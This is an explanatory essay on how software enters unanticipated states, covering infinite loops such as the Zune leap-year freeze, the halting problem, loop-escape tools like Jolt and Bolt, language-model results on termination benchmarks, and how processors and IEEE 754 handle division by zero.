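# When automated systems need a human: infinite loops, undefined arithmetic and other states their designers did not foresee

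## Software outside the cases its designers planned for

Designers write a program before they know exactly what conditions it will face. They write instructions for the inputs they expect and test a sample. This usually works, but sometimes a running program enters a state that nobody foresaw, or that somebody foresaw and handled badly. It may repeat the same steps without end, reach a division by zero, or hold a damaged record that no part of the system will repair. The machine still executes the next instruction, and whether that instruction suits the new state is largely a matter of luck.

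Engineers have built many mechanisms to handle states that a program's designers did not foresee, from automatic restarts to software that patches other software. When those mechanisms fail, many organisations still telephone a person. A few exact terms and one small example make it easier to discuss how the work is divided between machine and person.

### State, specification and exception

A program's state is everything the machine holds at a given moment that can affect what happens next: the values in memory, the contents of files and the current position in the list of instructions. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) also includes the connections between components and the physical condition of the hardware, and describes a system's behaviour as a sequence of states.

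Even a tiny program has far too many states to list. If it reads two 32-bit whole numbers, it can start from 2^64 different pairs, about 18 billion billion. Designers therefore write rules for classes of states, and a rule can easily cover a state its author never considered.

A specification, written or implied, states what a program should do. A system can fail its users by departing from its specification, or by following one that describes the intended function badly. Avižienis and colleagues point out that people may recognise the second kind of failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and that it can take judgment to say whether a failure has occurred at all.

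An unanticipated state is a condition of a running system for which its designers specified no correct response. This includes states that have a useless response, since designers often provide one, such as "try again", that nominally covers the state but doesn't help.

An exception is a signal that an operation could not finish normally. It interrupts the program unless the programmer has written a handler, which is code that runs in response to the signal. The programmer also decides what counts as normal. For example, a program can raise an exception when asked to divide by zero, or it can return zero and continue. An exception therefore doesn't always mean that something unexpected has happened, and some states the programmer didn't anticipate raise no exception.

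### The invoice with quantity 0

Take a small invoicing program. Each invoice arrives with a total and a quantity, and the program divides the total by the quantity to get the price of one unit. Invoices wait in a queue, and any invoice that the program fails to process goes back there for another try. In outline:

```
1  repeat for ever:
2      take the invoice at the front of the queue
3      try:
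4          unit price = total / quantity
5          write the unit price on the invoice and send it
6      if an exception interrupts line 4 or 5:
7          put the invoice at the back of the queue
```

The program correctly handles an invoice with a total of 200 and a quantity of 4. Line 2 takes the invoice, line 4 divides the total by the quantity to get 50, line 5 sends it, and line 1 starts the next round.

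The next invoice has a total of 120 and a quantity of 0. Line 2 takes it off the queue, and line 4 tries to divide 120 by 0, which is undefined because no number multiplied by 0 gives 120. In this program the division raises an exception, so line 5 doesn't run and the customer gets nothing. Line 6 catches the exception, and line 7 puts the invoice at the back of the queue with its total and quantity unchanged. When the invoice reaches the front again, line 4 fails in the same way. Nothing in the seven lines changes either number, so the loop never ends.

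Line 1 is also an endless loop, but the designers intended it, because a program that serves a queue should run all day. The fault is inside that loop, where the processing of this single invoice never finishes, although it was meant to. A check that the program is still running would not detect this fault, and no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

Each line is reasonable. Line 7 is there because many exceptions have temporary causes, such as a database that is busy for a second, and a second try then succeeds. Spring's *Dead-Letter Queue Processing*, a documentation page for a Java framework, says that developers may want to send failed messages back to their original queue if the cause is transient, but warns that this could produce an infinite loop if the cause is permanent.

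Microsoft's *Handling Poison Messages* describes how an application can take a message from a Windows queue, hit an error and abort, which automatically returns the message to the queue. This can repeat until the message exceeds a maximum number of deliveries and is considered a "poison message". Such a message can also hold up valid ones.

In the invoicing program the harm builds more slowly, because a failed invoice goes to the back of the queue. Suppose a firm issues 5,000 invoices a day and one in a thousand has a quantity of 0. Each day, five more invoices get permanently stuck in the queue. Every evening, once the valid invoices have gone out, the program spends all its time retrying the stuck ones and failing.

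### Fault, error and failure

Fault, error and failure are near synonyms in everyday speech, but engineers who work on dependability distinguish them. In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell define a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may cause a later failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, and it lies dormant until some input activates it.

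The fault in the invoicing program has been in line 4 since it was written. It stays dormant when an invoice has a quantity of 1, 4 or 500, but a quantity of 0 activates it. The error is the resulting state inside the system, in which the invoice stays in the queue no matter how many passes the program makes. The failure occurs when a customer should have received the invoice but has not. This may happen days after the error, and many errors never lead to a failure. If a clerk corrects the invoice before it is due, the customer never learns of the error.

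Avižienis and colleagues call an error detected if a message or signal indicates its presence, and latent if none does. The exception in line 4 is such a signal, so the program briefly detects the error. But line 6 catches the exception and line 7 reports it to no one, so the failure is silent from outside the program. A quantity of −3 would be worse. Line 4 would compute a unit price of −40 without raising an exception, and line 5 would send the invoice. That error would stay latent at least until the customer read the invoice.

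A failure in one system can act as a fault in another system that relies on its output. Suppose the firm's bookkeeping software adds up the invoices that have gone out. It never receives the invoice for 120, so the month's revenue comes out 120 short, although the bookkeeping code is correct. Somebody who starts from the wrong revenue figure has to work backwards through two systems to reach line 4.

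One could argue about whether to stop tracing the causes at line 4. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* gives the example of a specifier who leaves a function out of the description. The finished system then lacks that function, and users discover the gap when an input calls for it. The invoice fits this pattern if the specification read "print the total divided by the quantity" and didn't mention 0. In that case the programmer did as asked and the fault is in the specification. One could also blame the entry form that accepted a 0, or the clerk who typed it. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that the chain of causes could run back indefinitely (why do programmers make mistakes?). They describe the fault as a concept that serves to stop the regress, at a point that depends on who is looking. A developer and a repair shop will stop in different places. The choice matters because people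 repair whatever they have named as the fault.

### The four steps of a recovery

Recovery takes four steps, whether a person or a program carries it out: detecting that something is wrong, diagnosing the problem, deciding what the right outcome would be, and bringing that outcome about.

The invoicing program raises an exception as soon as a division fails, but the exception is the same for the first failure and the ten-thousandth, so it doesn't reveal the loop. Detecting the loop requires a record of earlier attempts, and a count on each invoice would be enough. Microsoft provides such a count for its queues, and the queue service described in AWS's *Capturing problematic messages in Amazon SQS* can move a message to a separate queue after a set number of failures.

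A line in a log file can record that the quantity is 0, but a deeper diagnosis has to explain why, and there are several possible reasons.

| What lies behind the 0 | Right outcome | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk typed 0 instead of 10 | An invoice for 10 units at 12 each | Correct the quantity and requeue the invoice |
| The 120 is a flat call-out charge with no units | An invoice with a total and no unit price | Change the program so that it skips the division for flat charges |
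| The customer cancelled, and the old total stayed in the record | No invoice | Take the record out of the queue |
| The work took 0.4 hours, and the database keeps only whole numbers | An invoice for 0.4 hours at 300 an hour | Change how the database stores quantities, and check past invoices |

All four rows begin with a total of 120 and a quantity of 0, so those two numbers can't distinguish them. The evidence that can is in the order, the delivery note, the design of the database or the memory of whoever took the call.

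The fault in the last row can also produce wrong invoices without raising an exception. If the database cuts 0.4 down to 0, it also cuts 1.6 down to 1, so a 1.6-hour job with a total of 480 was invoiced at 480 an hour instead of 300. Somebody who treats the 0 as an isolated error will not find that invoice.

The right-hand columns of the table depend on the decision about what to do. Sometimes that decision follows directly from the diagnosis, as with the typing slip. The cancelled order is less clear, because one firm would drop the matter and another would charge a cancellation fee. The designers of the Spring framework faced the same difficulty and provided no standard mechanism for handling messages in the failure queue, on the grounds that nobody can anticipate how users would want to dispose of them.

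Acting may only require editing one field, but it can also go wrong by itself. Suppose a programmer stops the loop by adding a line that replaces any quantity of 0 with 1. The exceptions stop, the queue empties, and the customer receives an invoice for one unit at 120. That invoice is false if the 0 came from the typing slip, the cancelled order or the 0.4 hours, and misleading if it came from the flat charge. The absence of exceptions is therefore not enough to show that the system has recovered.

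The standard engineering account of recovery, from Avižienis and colleagues, divides the work after detection a little differently, into error handling and fault handling. Error handling removes the error from the state by returning to an earlier saved state (rollback), moving to a new sound state (rollforward), or using spare information to reconstruct what is missing (compensation). Fault handling keeps the fault from becoming active again, and it begins by diagnosing the error's location and cause. Line 7 amounts to a rollback without fault handling. It restores the invoice to its condition before the attempt, which is also the condition that activates the fault. If each invoice also carried a product code, the program could compensate by looking up the unit price in a price list.

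That account has no item corresponding to "decide", probably because fault tolerance deals with faults that designers foresaw, and they settled the right outcome for those when they wrote the specification. In an unforeseen state, the right outcome has not been settled, so deciding is a separate step here.

The same literature distinguishes fault tolerance, which a system manages from within, from maintenance, which requires an external agent. The agent can be a repairer, but Avižienis and colleagues also give test equipment and the remote reloading of software as examples. Whether a system recovered by itself therefore depends on where one draws its boundary. They add that if the boundary includes both the system and the people who repair it, the repair becomes fault tolerance within the larger system.

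### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop cannot proceed until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds without waiting, but a person watches and can step in. A fully automated system has no person in either role.

The loop in these phrases differs from the invoicing program's endless loop. It seems to come from control engineering, where a controller compares the result of each action with the intended result and adjusts the next action. Bekey (1969), in *The Human Operator in Control Systems*, treats a person as one element in such a circuit. A display shows the operator the gap between the desired and actual response, and the operator moves a joystick or handwheel to close it. Bekey traces this line of research to tank turrets and anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War.

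"On the loop" later appeared in a 2009 US Air Force plan for unmanned aircraft. The Air Force expected people to move increasingly from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions and keep the ability to override. The loop is a decision cycle, which Air & Space Forces Magazine lists as observe, orient, decide and act, similar to the four recovery steps. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, then used the phrases to sort robotic weapons into three classes, with "out of the loop" for those that select and attack targets without any human input. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) notes that the corresponding US directive uses "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" where the campaigners say "on the loop".

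The invoicing program can take any of the three forms. With a clerk in the loop, it sets aside the invoice with quantity 0 until the clerk decides what to do. With a clerk on the loop, the program applies its own rule, perhaps treating every 0 as a flat charge, and lists each action on a screen where the clerk can reverse it. In the fully automated form, the program applies the rule and nobody checks the result. The seven lines above are also fully automated, and their only rule is to try again.

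Describing a system as having a human on the loop does not establish how much that person contributes. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. By that test, a clerk who clears the whole list every Friday with one click is also effectively out of the loop, and this supervision would not help the customer with the 0.4 hours.

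## How infinite loops arise and what can be detected

Endlessly retrying the invoice with quantity 0 is only one way a computation can fail to finish, and a test that catches this kind of loop can miss the others.

### Three forms of non-termination

Some loops return to an identical state. If the queue holds a single stuck invoice, each pass of the invoicing program leaves memory exactly as it was. With five stuck invoices, the queue rotates and the same state returns after five passes. On a deterministic machine, where the present state alone determines the next one, a single exact repetition proves that the program will loop forever, because whatever followed that state the first time will follow it again.

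Other loops change state for ever. A small example comes from Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, a study of whether language models can tell which programs finish:

```
while x is even:
    x = x + 2
```

If x starts at 4, it becomes 6, 8, 10 and so on. The loop can't end, because adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. Comparing states would not reveal this, since no value repeats. In the invoicing program, a count of attempts on each invoice would also make every state new.

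Sometimes several components keep triggering one another, even though none of them loops on its own. Suppose the firm's billing system raises any quantity of 0 to a minimum charge of 1, and its timesheet system corrects any invoice that disagrees with the timesheet. If the timesheet shows 0, the billing rule changes the invoice to 1, the timesheet rule changes it back to 0, and the cycle repeats. Each rule finishes within milliseconds and does what its author intended, so a tool that examines either program alone will find nothing wrong. If both systems log their changes, their combined state never repeats, because the logs keep growing. Two mailboxes with automatic replies can get stuck in the same way, and so can AI agents that keep repeating steps.

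Lamelas Marcote and Monperrus (2015), in *Automatic Repair of Infinite Loops*, define an infinite loop as one whose body no longer changes the part of the state that the loop's condition reads. The definition usefully ignores changes to logs and counters that don't affect the exit. It seems slightly too narrow, though, because it excludes the infinite loop above, which changes x on every pass and reads x in its condition.

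### The leap-year loop in the Zune

On 31 December 2008, many of Microsoft's Zune portable music players froze, all of them the 30 GB model from 2006. Microsoft's *Advisory* (2008) attributed this to a bug in the internal clock driver, which mishandled the last day of a leap year.

As *Leap year and the Zune* (2009) explains, the clock stored the date as a number of days counted from 1 January 1980, and a routine had to convert that number into a year. Princeton CITP's *Debugging the Zune Blackout* prints the faulty code. In the notation of the invoicing example it looks like this:

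```
1  year = 1980
2  while days > 365:
3      if year is a leap year:
4          if days > 366:
5              days = days - 366
6              year = year + 1
7      else:
8          days = days - 365
9          year = year + 1
```

The routine repeatedly subtracts a year's worth of days from `days` and adds one to `year`. When less than a full year is left, `year` holds the current year and `days` holds the day within it.

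If 1 January 1980 is day 1, then 31 December 2008 is day 10,593, the number that Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues, in *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair*, also use. (Princeton CITP's walk-through starts from 10,592, which is one too low. From that value the loop would end normally.) The two variables then take these values:

| Passes completed | year | days |
|---|---|---|
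| 0 | 1980 | 10,593 |
| 1 | 1981 | 10,227 |
| 2 | 1982 | 9,862 |
| 3 | 1983 | 9,497 |
| 4 | 1984 | 9,132 |
| 8 | 1988 | 7,671 |
| 12 | 1992 | 6,210 |
| 16 | 1996 | 4,749 |
| 20 | 2000 | 3,288 |
| 24 | 2004 | 1,827 |
| 25 | 2005 | 1,461 |
| 26 | 2006 | 1,096 |
| 27 | 2007 | 731 |
| 28 | 2008 | 366 |
| 29 | 2008 | 366 |
| 30 | 2008 | 366 |

The first 28 passes correctly reach day 366 of 2008, which was 31 December. Because 366 is greater than 365, the condition on line 2 is true and another pass begins. 2008 is a leap year, so line 4 tests whether 366 is greater than 366. It isn't, so lines 5 and 6 don't run. Lines 8 and 9 don't run either, because the `else` on line 7 belongs to line 3. Control returns to line 2 with both variables unchanged, which makes this a loop of the identical-state form.

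A day later the same code works. The count starts at 10,594, reaches 367 after 28 passes, gets past line 4 and ends as day 1 of 2009. Only one date in 1,461 triggers the fault, and the model dates from 2006, so its owners had never used it on such a date. A tester who tried a few dozen dates would probably have missed the fault. Testing every date up to 2040 would have caught it and taken about 22,000 very short runs.

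The player ran this code while starting up, according to Microsoft's *hello w0rld0*, so owners could not escape the loop by restarting the player that day. Microsoft told them to let the battery run flat and restart the player after noon GMT on 1 January. The routine receives its day count at the start, which probably explains why a player already in the loop needed a restart as well as a new date. Owners could follow these instructions without diagnosing the fault, but doing so left line 4 unchanged, so the loop could recur on 31 December 2012.

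The correct repair is to leave the loop when `days` is 366 in a leap year. Changing line 4 to "days ≥ 366" would also end the loop, but with `year` at 2009 and `days` at 0, a date that doesn't exist. A reader of the Princeton post reported that the same source file contained an almost identical routine without the fault.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

It would be very useful to have a program that could take any code and tell whether it will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write one. The argument assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction:

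1. Suppose somebody has written a program `halts`. It takes the text of any program p and any input x. It always finishes, and it returns "yes" if p would finish on x and "no" if p would run for ever.
2. A program's text is itself data, so a program can receive its own text as input, in the way that a word counter can count the words in its own source code. `halts(p, p)` must therefore return an answer for every program p.
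3. With `halts` available, anyone can write this second program:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) returns "yes":
        repeat for ever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

4. Now run `contrary` on its own text. Its first line calls `halts(contrary, contrary)`, which must return "yes" or "no".
5. If the answer is "yes", `contrary` goes into the endless loop. It never finishes, so "yes" was wrong.
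6. If the answer is "no", `contrary` stops at once. It does finish, so "no" was wrong.

Both possible answers are wrong, so `halts` cannot be right about every program. The argument doesn't depend on how `halts` works or how fast it runs, so a cleverer version would fail too. Mathematicians call a problem like this undecidable, meaning that no single procedure gives the correct answer in every case.

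Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. His theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program does rather than on how its text is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. For example, it is easy to check whether a program's text contains the word "while", but whether the program ever sends an invoice with a negative unit price is a semantic property and therefore undecidable. Sultan and colleagues also list memory safety and the equivalence of two programs among the undecidable properties.

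The proof shows that a checker for such a property would solve the halting problem. For example, a checker for the property "returns 0 for every input" could be given a new program that runs p on x, throws away the result and returns 0. This program returns 0 for every input if p finishes on x, and otherwise never returns. The checker would therefore determine whether p finishes on x, which step 6 ruled out. The construction works for other semantic properties with small changes.

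Whether a program follows its specification is usually also a non-trivial semantic property, so no tool can check every program against every specification, even if the specifications are perfect.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems concern procedures that must always give the right answer. Kling (2012) points out in *Detecting and Escaping Infinite Loops Using Bolt* that a program can still recognise some programs that never finish, despite Turing's result. A checker that may return "don't know" avoids the contradiction, because `contrary` cannot turn "don't know" into a wrong answer. Practical tools all use this option.

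Many individual programs are easy to decide, such as the Zune routine, where a few minutes of reading are enough. Short code isn't always easy, though. Consider this loop:

```
while n > 1:
    if n is even:
        n = n / 2
    otherwise:
        n = 3n + 1
```

If n starts at 6, it becomes 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1, where the loop ends. Mathematicians have been trying since the 1930s to determine whether the loop ends for every starting number.

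Turing's proof also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states. If it is deterministic and receives no outside input, then after at most 2^n steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will never stop. A checker can therefore determine whether a program on such a machine will stop by running it for 2^n steps and seeing whether it has finished.

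This doesn't contradict Turing. The checker has to hold the n bits of the machine it simulates and a counter that can reach 2^n, so it needs roughly twice as much memory as that machine. Neither the checker nor a program that contains it, like `contrary`, fits into an n-bit machine.

This checker can take too long to run. With 10 bits it needs 1,024 steps. With 64 bits, enough for two ordinary whole numbers, it needs about 585 years at a billion steps a second. With one kilobyte, the number of steps has 2,467 digits. Storage is a smaller problem, since the checker doesn't have to keep every state. It can save the state at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and compare each new state only with the last one it saved. Once the program is in a cycle, this method eventually detects it, though that can still take centuries.

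How long the loop that adds 2 to an even number takes to repeat a value depends heavily on the size of x. If x occupies 32 bits and wraps round when it overflows, the loop returns to its first value after about 2 billion passes, which takes perhaps two seconds. If a programmer widens x to 64 bits, the loop has the same fault but takes 292 years to return to its first value.

Real programs also receive outside input. A message from the network can change the state of a loop that seemed stuck, so a repeated state is weaker evidence of an infinite loop when the program is waiting for a message. In Kling's tests, however, programs in an infinite loop tended to return to an earlier state quickly, which is more encouraging than the worst case suggests.

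### Proving that a loop ends

One can often prove, without running a loop, that it will end. The usual method is to find a ranking function, an expression in the program's variables that always gives a whole number, never goes below zero while the loop continues, and falls by at least 1 on every pass. A whole number cannot fall for ever without going below zero, so a loop with a ranking function must end.

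Here is a short loop, adapted from one of the examples that Sultan and colleagues gave to their models:

```
i = 0
j = 0
while i < 10:
    j = j + 1
    i = i + 1
```

The expression 10 − i works. It is a whole number because i is. Whenever the condition holds, i is at most 9, so 10 − i is at least 1. Each pass adds 1 to i, which lowers 10 − i by 1. The expression starts at 10, so the loop makes ten passes. The variable j grows throughout, but the proof doesn't use j.

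In the Zune routine, the natural candidate for a ranking function is `days`. Line 5 lowers it by 366 and line 8 by 365. But when the year is a leap year and `days` is exactly 366, the loop takes a path on which neither line runs, so `days` doesn't fall. The proof fails in this case, which identifies the one date on which the player will freeze. Pedro Vasconcelos, a commenter on the Princeton CITP post, similarly wrote that automatic analysis of the code could have revealed a path that changes none of the loop's variables. If a programmer adds an exit from the loop on that path, `days` becomes a valid ranking function.

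A failed attempt doesn't always mean there is a fault, since a different expression might work. To prove that a loop never ends, one needs a set of states where the loop's condition holds and a pass from any of them leads back into the set. For the loop that adds 2, the even numbers form such a set. For the Zune, the set contains only the state where `year` is 2008 and `days` is 366.

Engineers can also impose a ranking function on a computation that might otherwise run forever. On the Internet, each data packet carries a small counter that every router lowers by 1, and a router that brings the counter to 0 discards the packet. Two misconfigured routers can therefore pass a packet back and forth only a limited number of times, although neither contains a faulty loop. Microsoft's message queues similarly limit how many times a message can be delivered, and a timeout is a cruder version that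 counts seconds. All of these limits end the repetition without producing the right outcome, since the packet is lost and the customer still has no invoice.

### Language models on 2,328 termination tasks

Verification tools search for proofs of this kind automatically, and their developers compare them at SV-COMP, the International Competition on Software Verification. Sultan and colleagues gave the 2,328 termination tasks from the 2025 competition to five language models. Each task is to decide whether a C program finishes for every possible input. About 66% of the programs do. The programs range in length from 45 to almost 97,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

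A model could return "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". With "does not terminate" it also had to supply a witness, a graph of program states and transitions that contains a cycle and so describes an endless run. UAutomizer, one of the established verification tools, then checked whether the program could really follow that path. The competition's scoring heavily penalises mistakes:

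| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "does not terminate", valid witness | +1 |
| Correct "does not terminate", invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

Under these rules, answering "terminates" has a positive expected score only if the probability of being right is above 32/34, or about 94%. The threshold for "does not terminate" is the same even if the witness is certain to be valid.

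The researchers collected 20 answers from each model for each program and scored them in two ways. In the first, they picked one answer at random. In the second, they drew ten of the 20, set aside any that were "unknown", and kept the verdict only if the rest agreed. Otherwise they recorded "unknown".

| System | One answer | Ten answers that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
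| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The maximum possible score was 4,079. Among the specialised tools, PROTON scored 3,685, UAutomizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219. With the agreement rule, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, behind PROTON. The rule matters most for the weaker models. Qwen3-32B gains 2,670 points from it, because its ten answers often disagree when some are wrong, and an "unknown" loses no points.

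The models' witnesses were much worse than their verdicts. When the models correctly stated that a program does not terminate, UAutomizer accepted only 41.4% of GPT-5's witnesses and 40.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Most of the rejected graphs were well formed but failed the check of their content, and GPT-5 made no formatting errors. The competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, so acceptance rates under its rules would probably be somewhat higher.

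The missing proof is a serious gap for somebody who has to act on the verdict. A program can check a valid witness in less than a second, but a correct verdict with a bad witness looks the same as a wrong verdict until a person or another tool investigates. The "terminates" verdicts had even less support, because the models only had to return the verdict, without a ranking function or any other argument. These verdicts are worth 2 points each and make up most of the score. When PROTON finds no endless loop, it doesn't offer a proof either, but falls back on checks that give high confidence.

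GPT-5 made almost no mistakes on simple loops, arrays and recursion, but failed on 15% of the programs with several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side. All the models did worse on longer code. These weaknesses matter in practice because the programs people most need help with tend to be long and to do several things at once.

The tasks and their correct answers are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because scores fall as programs get longer, models without step-by-step reasoning do much worse, and renaming functions and variables in a related set of programs did not lower scores. These arguments are reasonable, but none rules out some benefit from memory. The comparison with the tools is also inexact, because the tools ran under fixed limits on processor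 time and memory, while the models ran on other hardware and produced many answers per program.

The researchers tried an easier format as well, in which the model states the inputs that cause the endless loop. One of their examples amounts to this:

```
while y > 0:
    if x < 0:
        y = -x - 1
    otherwise:
        y = y - 1
```

If x is 0 or more, y counts down and the loop ends. If x is −1, the first pass sets y to 0 and the loop ends too. If x is −5, every pass sets y to 4, so the loop never ends. The loop is therefore endless exactly when x is below −1 and y starts above 0. On 40 short programs like this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the exact condition for an endless loop in 87% of single attempts, and within three attempts in 96%. On 40 programs with products and squares, the figures fell to 77% and 87%. Such a condition is more useful to someone repairing the program than a yes-or-no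 answer, because it shows which inputs to look for in the records.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025, so the scores may well understate what newer models can do. Better scores would not contradict Turing's proof, which rules out a perfect checker but not one that is right 99% of the time. Whether people face the same limit is a separate question.

### Escaping from a loop in a running program

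A person whose program has frozen can't wait for its developers to analyse the code. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, was in this position when Microsoft Word went into an infinite loop with about an hour of his work unsaved. He paused Word with a debugger, a tool for inspecting and controlling a running program. He then moved Word's current position to an instruction just past the end of the loop and let it continue. Word worked normally again, and he saved his document.

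He described this in an email to a colleague, Martin Rinard, whose group built a tool that does something similar for people without a debugger or the skill to use one. Carbin, Misailovic and colleagues, in *Detecting and Escaping Infinite Loops with Jolt*, explain how it works:

1. Before anything goes wrong, a special compiler adds a small marker at the entry, the body and the exits of every loop in the program. In tests the markers slowed programs by at most 8.6%.
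2. A user who suspects an infinite loop picks the frozen program from a list, and Jolt attaches itself to it.
3. At the start of each pass, Jolt takes a snapshot of the values that the previous pass wrote. It can ignore everything else in memory, because a value that no instruction wrote has not changed. In the tests a snapshot took less than a kilobyte.
4. Jolt compares the snapshot with the one from the pass before. If both contain the same locations with the same values, it reports an infinite loop.
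5. If the user chooses to escape, Jolt makes the program jump to the first statement after the loop and continue from there.

In the test on ctags, a program that indexes source code, the comparison picked up an infinite loop that searches a line of Python for the triple quotation marks that open and close long strings. Each pass should have started where the previous one stopped, but the programmer had given the search function the wrong variable, so every pass started from the beginning of the line. On a line where one long string ended and another began, each pass found the same quotation marks and left the same two variables with the same values.

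The definition of "the same state" has to exclude irrelevant changes. One loop in the text-search program grep printed invisible colour codes on every pass, which could change internal counters in a standard library. Those counters did not affect whether the loop would end, but they could have made every snapshot different. The researchers therefore gave Jolt a description of which effects of the library functions it could ignore.

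In tests on eight known infinite loops in five programs, Jolt detected seven, each in less than 0.6 seconds. It missed one in indent, a program that tidies the layout of C code. The loop reads text until it reaches the end of a line, but if the file ends in a particular kind of comment without a final line break, the loop never exits. Each pass adds another empty character to the output, so the state is new every time, and the program could eventually use up its memory and crash. A reader of the code can see that the growing output doesn't affect the exit, but Jolt couldn't detect the loop because it compares values without determining which of them matter.

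The indent case also shows why a user might escape from a loop instead of killing the program. By default, indent overwrites the file it is tidying, so killing it during the loop left the user with an empty file. Forcing a jump past the loop produced a correct file. For the small utilities ping and look, the output after an escape also matched that of a corrected version. (The paper's summary counts only two such matches, perhaps because the researchers had to force the escape from indent by hand.) For the loops in ctags and grep, the output was incomplete for some inputs but still more useful than what remained after killing the program. The damage usually stayed within the line or file that had caused the loop.

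Jolt compares only neighbouring passes, so it misses a loop that alternates between two states. It can also mistake a waiting thread for an infinite loop, because a thread may repeat an identical check while it waits for another to finish.

Its successor, Bolt, addresses both. Bolt compares each snapshot with a configurable number of earlier ones, so it found a loop in PHP that repeats every four passes and one in gawk that takes up to 20 passes to repeat. It also follows each thread separately and watches for interactions between threads. Bolt doesn't need a program's source code, so a user can attach it to ordinary software after a freeze, and it doesn't slow the program before then (Kling, Misailovic and colleagues, 2012, *Bolt*).

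Bolt can also escape a loop in more than one way, either by jumping past it or by returning from the function that contains it to any of the functions that called that function. Before trying either, it saves the program's state, so a user who dislikes the result can go back and try another exit. Kling applied Bolt to 13 loops in ten programs. His thesis reports that it detected 12 of them, although the later paper gives 11. For seven loops, the escape led to the same output as the developers' correction. For the other six, the output was partly correct, and in five of those cases Kling thought users would prefer it to the result of killing the program.

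A user has to suspect that the program is stuck, perhaps because a task that normally takes a second has taken five minutes, and then start either tool's check. If the tool detects a loop, the user chooses whether to escape, and with Bolt also judges whether the program's behaviour afterwards is acceptable. Once the user has approved a first escape, Jolt's "vigilant" mode can escape from further loops without asking. The user can also order an escape when Bolt cannot establish an infinite loop. Kling's thesis records one such case, in which the program continued successfully after the escape.

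## Division by zero and other undefined arithmetic

Some mechanical desk calculators divide by repeated subtraction. If the operator enters 120 divided by 0, the machine subtracts 0 from 120, is left with 120, and repeats the subtraction until somebody stops it. Electronic computers avoid this loop, but their designers had to decide what division by zero should produce, and they chose different answers.

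### Why the quotient has no value

The invoice's 120/0 has no answer, because no number multiplied by 0 gives 120. Dividing 0 by 0 has no single answer, because every number multiplied by 0 gives 0.

Mathematicians can't assign a value to division by zero and keep the other rules of arithmetic. Since 0 × 1 = 0 × 2, cancelling the zeros would give 1 = 2. Infinity doesn't fit every case either. The quotient heads towards infinity as the divisor approaches 0 from above, since 120/0.1 is 1,200 and 120/0.001 is 120,000. But it heads towards minus infinity if the divisor approaches 0 from below, since 120/(−0.001) is −120,000.

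A system can give division by zero a fixed value if its other rules allow for it. Lean and Rocq, two programs that check mathematical proofs, define 1/0 as 0 so that division always returns a value. This causes no contradiction, because their rule for cancelling still requires a nonzero divisor. The 0 is only a convention, though, and doesn't represent a real quantity such as a price.

### What processors and languages do

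A computer stores a whole number as a fixed-length pattern of bits, and every pattern stands for a number, so none is left to mean "undefined". When a program divides a whole number by zero, the processor therefore has to either interrupt the program or return an ordinary number that is wrong.

| Processor or language | Whole number divided by zero |
|---|---|
| x86 (most PCs and servers) | Trap: the processor interrupts the program |
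| ARM (most phones) | Returns 0 or traps, depending on the model and its settings |
| PowerPC | Returns a meaningless number and continues |
| C and C++ | Undefined behaviour |
| Python | Raises an exception, which the program can handle |

After a trap, the operating system usually ends the program unless the programmer has supplied a handler. Undefined behaviour is harder to plan for, because the language standard then allows the program to do anything. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may assume that the division never happens with a 0. Consider these lines in a C program:

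```
price = total / quantity
if quantity = 0:
    report an error
```

If a program divides by `quantity` on one line and checks whether it is 0 on the next, the compiler may conclude from the division that `quantity` can't be 0 and delete the check. The programmer should have put the check before the division.

### The five exceptions of IEEE 754

Most calculations with fractions use floating-point numbers, which store a sign, some significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. Since the 1980s most processors have followed IEEE 754, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It reserves bit patterns for plus and minus infinity and for NaN, "not a number", which stands for an undefined result. The standard defines five exceptions:

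| Exception | Example | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid operation | 0/0, ∞ − ∞, the square root of −1 | NaN |
| Division by zero | 120/0 | ∞ or −∞, depending on the signs |
| Overflow | 10^200 × 10^200 | Usually ∞ or −∞ |
| Underflow | 10^−200 × 10^−200 | 0 or a very small number |
| Inexact | 1/3 | The rounded value |

An exception in this sense is milder than the one in the invoicing program. According to Oracle's documentation, the system by default records that the exception occurred and continues with the default result. The record is a flag, a single bit that most programs never read. If a programmer enables a trap instead, the program aborts unless it has a handler.

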